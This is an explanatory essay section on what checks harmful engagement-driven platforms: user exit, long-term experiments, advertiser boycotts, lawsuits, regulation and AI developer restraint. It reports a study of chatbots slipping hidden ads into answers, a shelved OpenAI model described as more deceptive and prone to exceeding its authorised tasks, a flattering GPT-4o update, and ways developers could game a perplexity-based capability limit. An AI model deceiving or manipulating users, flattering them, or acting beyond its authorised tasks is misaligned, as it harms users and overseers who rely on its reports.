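For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. Some participants saw ads and others did not, and the chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5.

People had trouble detecting the ads and tended to prefer answers that contained hidden ones. Most began to view the ads negatively only once they reached the questions about the products in the questionnaire. When asked about the drawbacks of advertising in chatbots, 53 people mentioned worse answers, 39 mentioned bias towards sponsors and 26 mentioned manipulation. Twenty-two said the ads had reduced their trust in the chatbot.

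Some participants who noticed the ads asked the chatbot to stop including them. One told it to stop talking about *The Mandalorian*, a television series, and discuss *The Acolyte* instead. A company that measured only ratings and messages could count such a request as further engagement.

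## What pushes the other way: users, advertisers, law and company restraint

The fifth premise of the selection argument is that nothing corrects a harmful system quickly or strongly enough. In the earlier worked example, correcting 5% of the manipulative versions each round was enough to eliminate them, so correction doesn't have to be very strong to work. On real platforms, pressure to correct comes from users who leave, advertisers who stop paying, courts and regulators, and people inside the companies.

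### Whether users leave

If people reliably moved to products that served them better, a platform that treated its users badly would shrink. But Jeff Horwitz, who reported on Meta's scam ads, told the BBC in September 2026 that Meta had not lost users or advertising despite a decade of misinformation, scandals over teenagers' safety and low-quality AI video (Rijo, 2026, *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*). He cited an internal memo that described users who distrusted the company but kept logging in.

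Meta's financial results support his claim. Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used the company's apps in the third quarter of 2026, 3% more than a year earlier, and that revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion.

But these totals cannot show how much bad content hurts Meta's growth, because Meta might have grown faster without it. Measuring that requires comparing randomly chosen groups of users for long enough that people lose patience.

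### Tests that lasted for months

Platforms have run a few such tests. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) present examples gathered at two workshops with people from the industry.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off some quality checks, including those against clickbait | Posts viewed rose about 0.4% after a month | Users were less active than others after two years |
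| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered after three months and passed the comparison group's |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Use fell | Use was higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

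In all four cases, the version that was better for users eventually did better on the company's own measures. Meta's analysts kept the notification test running for a year because they suspected that annoying people less would help the company, according to *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Instagram also sent substantially fewer notifications, mainly when they were likely to change what a person did, and engagement did not decline (Meta described the method in 2022).

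But companies usually stop measuring much sooner. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. If switching off the quality checks raised activity by 0.45% at once, then lowered it by 0.05% a month as people lost interest, a two-week test would show a gain of about 0.43%. The gain would disappear after nine months, and after two years activity would be down by 0.75%. A team that relied on the two-week result would keep a change that harmed both users and the company.

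How often this happens is uncertain. The 26 experts at the 2026 workshop largely agreed that long tests rarely reverse the result of short ones, and that published examples exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But at that rate, a platform that ran 10,000 tests a year would make 500 decisions differently if it waited. The experts also named content quality as one of the areas where reversals are more common. And two months would have been too short to see the gain from fewer notifications.

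A company can judge changes over a longer period without waiting for its competitors, and can profit from doing so. This would remove much of the clickbait, but not everything that harms users. Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, still measures use, and harmful products such as cigarettes can also have high retention. Engagement ranking also does better than chronological feeds in long tests. In the 2020 election study, chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. On Twitter, people whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

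### What advertisers changed at YouTube

Most platforms get their money from advertisers, who can object to content that users keep watching. In March 2017, the British press reported that ads were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. As many as 250 big advertisers threatened to stop buying, according to *The algorithmic dance* (Kumar, 2019). In May, half the advertisers on YouTube's most popular channels stayed away, but major marketers were largely back within about four months of the boycott's start (Tubefilter, *Google Preferred Advertisers Return To YouTube Months After ‘Adpocalypse’ (Study)*, 2017). AT&T did not return until January 2019.

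The boycott barely affected revenue for the quarter at Google, YouTube's owner, according to Axios' *Google* (2017). Two firms that track advertising found that spending on YouTube stayed fairly stable, according to Digiday, although one of them did not cover Britain, where most of the withdrawals took place.

YouTube nevertheless made changes that outlasted the boycott. It refunded some advertisers and let them avoid five broad categories of video. It promised to have 10,000 people monitoring content by the end of 2018 (Tubefilter, 2019). It also made it harder for new channels to earn money. From April 2017, a channel needed 10,000 lifetime views. From early 2018, it needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing within a year, which is 48,000 views at an average of five minutes each.

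Advertisers can therefore discourage harmful content, and even a short boycott can change a platform's rules for years. But advertisers favor content that is safe for their brands. YouTube's new guidelines classed videos about war, political conflict or sexual abuse as generally unsuitable for ads, even if they were news reports with no graphic pictures. Kumar suspects that YouTube also shows such videos to fewer people, since it earns nothing from them. The guidelines gave publishers a financial reason to stop covering these subjects, regardless of the quality of their coverage.

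### The Facebook boycott of 2020

In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped buying ads on Facebook to protest its handling of hate speech. Facebook's revenue for that quarter rose 22% to $21.5 billion, as Abril (2020) reports in *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago*. Microsoft, its third-largest advertiser the year before, cut its spending from an average of $5.1 million a month in the previous quarter to almost nothing. Three months at the earlier rate would have come to about $15 million, or 0.07% of Facebook's revenue for the boycott quarter.

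Small and medium-sized businesses supplied much of the growth, as the pandemic moved their sales online. The number of active advertisers rose by a million after July, according to MediaPost's *What Boycott?*. A boycott by a few hundred large advertisers does little harm to a platform with millions of small ones. Twitter was more exposed. Its ad revenue in the last three weeks of June was 15% lower than a year earlier, which the company attributed to the protest (eMarketer's *Despite media attention, this summer’s Facebook ad boycott*), but it recovered in the next quarter.

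Facebook did tighten its rules that year, adding bans on content such as Holocaust denial and pictures of people in blackface. Abril attributes this to intense pressure, but the boycott was only part of it. Most advertisers returned before Facebook had carried out most of the changes it had promised, according to Digiday, and by early August only five of its 20 largest US advertisers had not returned. Some of the money went to rivals. Lego began buying ads on YouTube and Snapchat, but it also bought them on Instagram, which Facebook owns.

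Losing one advertiser costs a large platform almost nothing, so an effective boycott needs many companies to act together. Such coordination has become legally riskier in the United States. In April 2026, the FTC (2026) and a group of states took action against the largest advertising agencies for alleged collusion. All six had settled by the end of June, according to MediaPost's *FTC* (2026). X had also sued an international federation of advertisers for allegedly coordinating a boycott, and they settled in July, according to TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026). An advertiser can still leave a platform on its own, but it may now hesitate to ask others to join it.

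### YouTube's 2019 change

Companies sometimes limit what they recommend without an immediate threat. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending potentially harmful videos but keep them on the site for anyone who searched for them. Meta allegedly did the opposite, relaxing its limits on borderline content to compete with TikTok.

*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) examined sharing on Twitter and Reddit. People there became less likely over time to share the conspiracy videos that YouTube seemed to have stopped recommending, and they shared more mainstream news. YouTube's decision therefore seems to have reduced the spread of these videos on sites it didn't control. But sharing from conspiracy channels increased, which may mean that their owners or audiences had adapted.

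The rival most likely to gain was BitChute, a video site with looser rules. *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022) cites evidence that BitChute was growing, that some creators used both sites, and that videos could move there after YouTube removed them. But BitChute opened in 2017, so the 2019 change cannot explain all of its growth. BitChute also tended to attract the material that YouTube was trying to stop promoting. A company may be able to tolerate losing users if its restraint mainly sends them to a small, notorious rival, whereas Meta feared losing ordinary users to TikTok.

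### Restraint by AI developers

AI companies have also shown some restraint recently. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model was also reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

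Unlike the flattering GPT-4o update, this model never reached the public. Rivals may have won some customers during the delay, but they didn't leave OpenAI far behind. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis then ranked it second overall, behind a model from Anthropic and ahead of one from Google.

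The safer choice may also have been the more profitable one in this case. A business that lets a model act on its behalf will not want one that deceives it or exceeds its instructions. Flattery is a different kind of fault, because customers may like it.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

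Moonshot kept its position despite that modest sacrifice. In early December, its Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models whose weights anyone can download, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Few customers choose a model for its skill at cyberattacks, so removing some of that skill loses little business. The safety benefit is also limited, since the model can still do most of what the test measures and people who download it can train it further.

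### Verdicts and a settlement

Courts can make harm expensive for companies even when users and advertisers stay. In March 2026, Meta lost two cases within two days. It was ordered to pay $375 million in the New Mexico case, according to *Know Your Enemy*, a list of complaints against Meta by the campaign group Rebel Tech Alliance. In the other case, the Instagram addiction trial in Los Angeles, the jury found for the young woman who had sued.

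In August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, less than ten days into another trial. It denied the allegations. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, describe the main terms:

- **Money:** Meta guarantees $12 billion and may pay up to $17.1 billion.
- **Use:** Meta limits teenagers' daily time and night-time access, and prompts them to take breaks.
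- **Design:** it hides like counts from teenagers by default, offers them a chronological feed and bars certain "cosmetic procedure" filters.
- **Checks:** it must learn to tell children, teenagers and adults apart within a year, and give an independent auditor access to its data and staff.

The daily limit is two hours, according to Rijo. Instagram had lifted an earlier ban on filters, partly to stay competitive in Asia, more than six years before this one.

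The guaranteed payment is large, but it equals about 17 days of Meta's revenue. Meta still made a profit of $9.86 billion in the quarter when it recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement. The required changes to its products may therefore matter more than the money.

They also have gaps. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a person scrolls. The auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, said the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so outsiders may never see whether teenagers' use changed.

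### Rules in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing features including infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommender system.

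An optional feed probably changes little by itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use the ranking controls that platforms offer. The large drop in use in 2020 happened because researchers changed people's feeds for them. A law that changed the default would affect users and revenue much more than one that added a setting, and companies would resist it more.

Enforcement also depends on information. Violating Britain's online safety rules can cost a company up to 10% of its global income, but in October 2026 Meta, TikTok and X were challenging the regulator's requests for detailed figures on content moderation, according to *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). The clearest measured effects of law on these companies' products still come from advertising, where a US court checked the delivery of housing ads and Taiwan threatened a fine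 for each unverified scam ad. Both governments could count individual violations, which is much harder to do for harms such as lost sleep.

### Why a rule for everyone costs each company less

Suppose two similar platforms each earn 100 from teenagers. A limit on night-time use costs a platform 5 because some teenagers go to sleep, and another 10 because others switch to a rival that has no limit. With these invented numbers, a platform earns:

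| | Rival has no limit | Rival has the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Platform has no limit | 100 | 110 |
| Platform has the limit | 85 | 95 |

A platform earns 15 more without the limit whatever its rival does, so neither adopts it. A company that owned both platforms would lose only 5 on each by adopting it. In this example, competition accounts for two-thirds of the incentive to go without the limit, and a monopolist would still have the remaining third because the limit reduces revenue.

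If a platform without the limit expects to pay 20 in damages, its earnings in the top row fall to 80 or 90, and adopting the limit becomes the better choice in both columns. A rule that binds both platforms costs each of them 5, instead of the 15 a platform loses by adopting the limit alone, so they have less reason to fight it. But each could still gain 15 by secretly breaking the rule. If a regulator catches half of the violations, the penalty must exceed 30 to deter them.

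Meta's settlement has a clause of this kind. About $5 billion of the total depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta will also tighten its daily limit and lengthen the night-time block. Meta has also publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to adopt time limits, as Holt (2026) reports in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*.

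The clause is some of the best evidence that rivalry affects how far a company will go to protect its users, because Meta agreed to accept stricter limits if its rivals had them too. It doesn't show that Meta wants to protect users. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said the company was trying to move the whole industry to strict age checks, and a company that already has to pay for such checks benefits when its competitors have to pay for them too.

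### Shared limits on AI

AI companies have proposed something similar for the capabilities of their models. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). If all its rivals signed and kept to the agreement, a company could stop at a limit without fearing that they would use the time to overtake it.

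The limits need a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gave the right word a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Lower scores mean better prediction, so an agreement might bar developers from going below a certain score until they met the safety conditions.

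Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and instead train it by trial and error to write software or run experiments, which could make the model far more capable without breaching the limit.

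This objection says that selection would also act on the proposed remedy. Developers under a perplexity limit would keep whichever methods added the most ability without lowering the score, just as publishers keep whichever headlines add clicks. This would be harder if there were several measures and outside testers could choose new tasks without warning. OpenAI's proposal allows the limits to evolve, so the companies could also replace a measure that someone had learned to game, but they would have to agree on the replacement while at least one of them was benefiting from the old measure.
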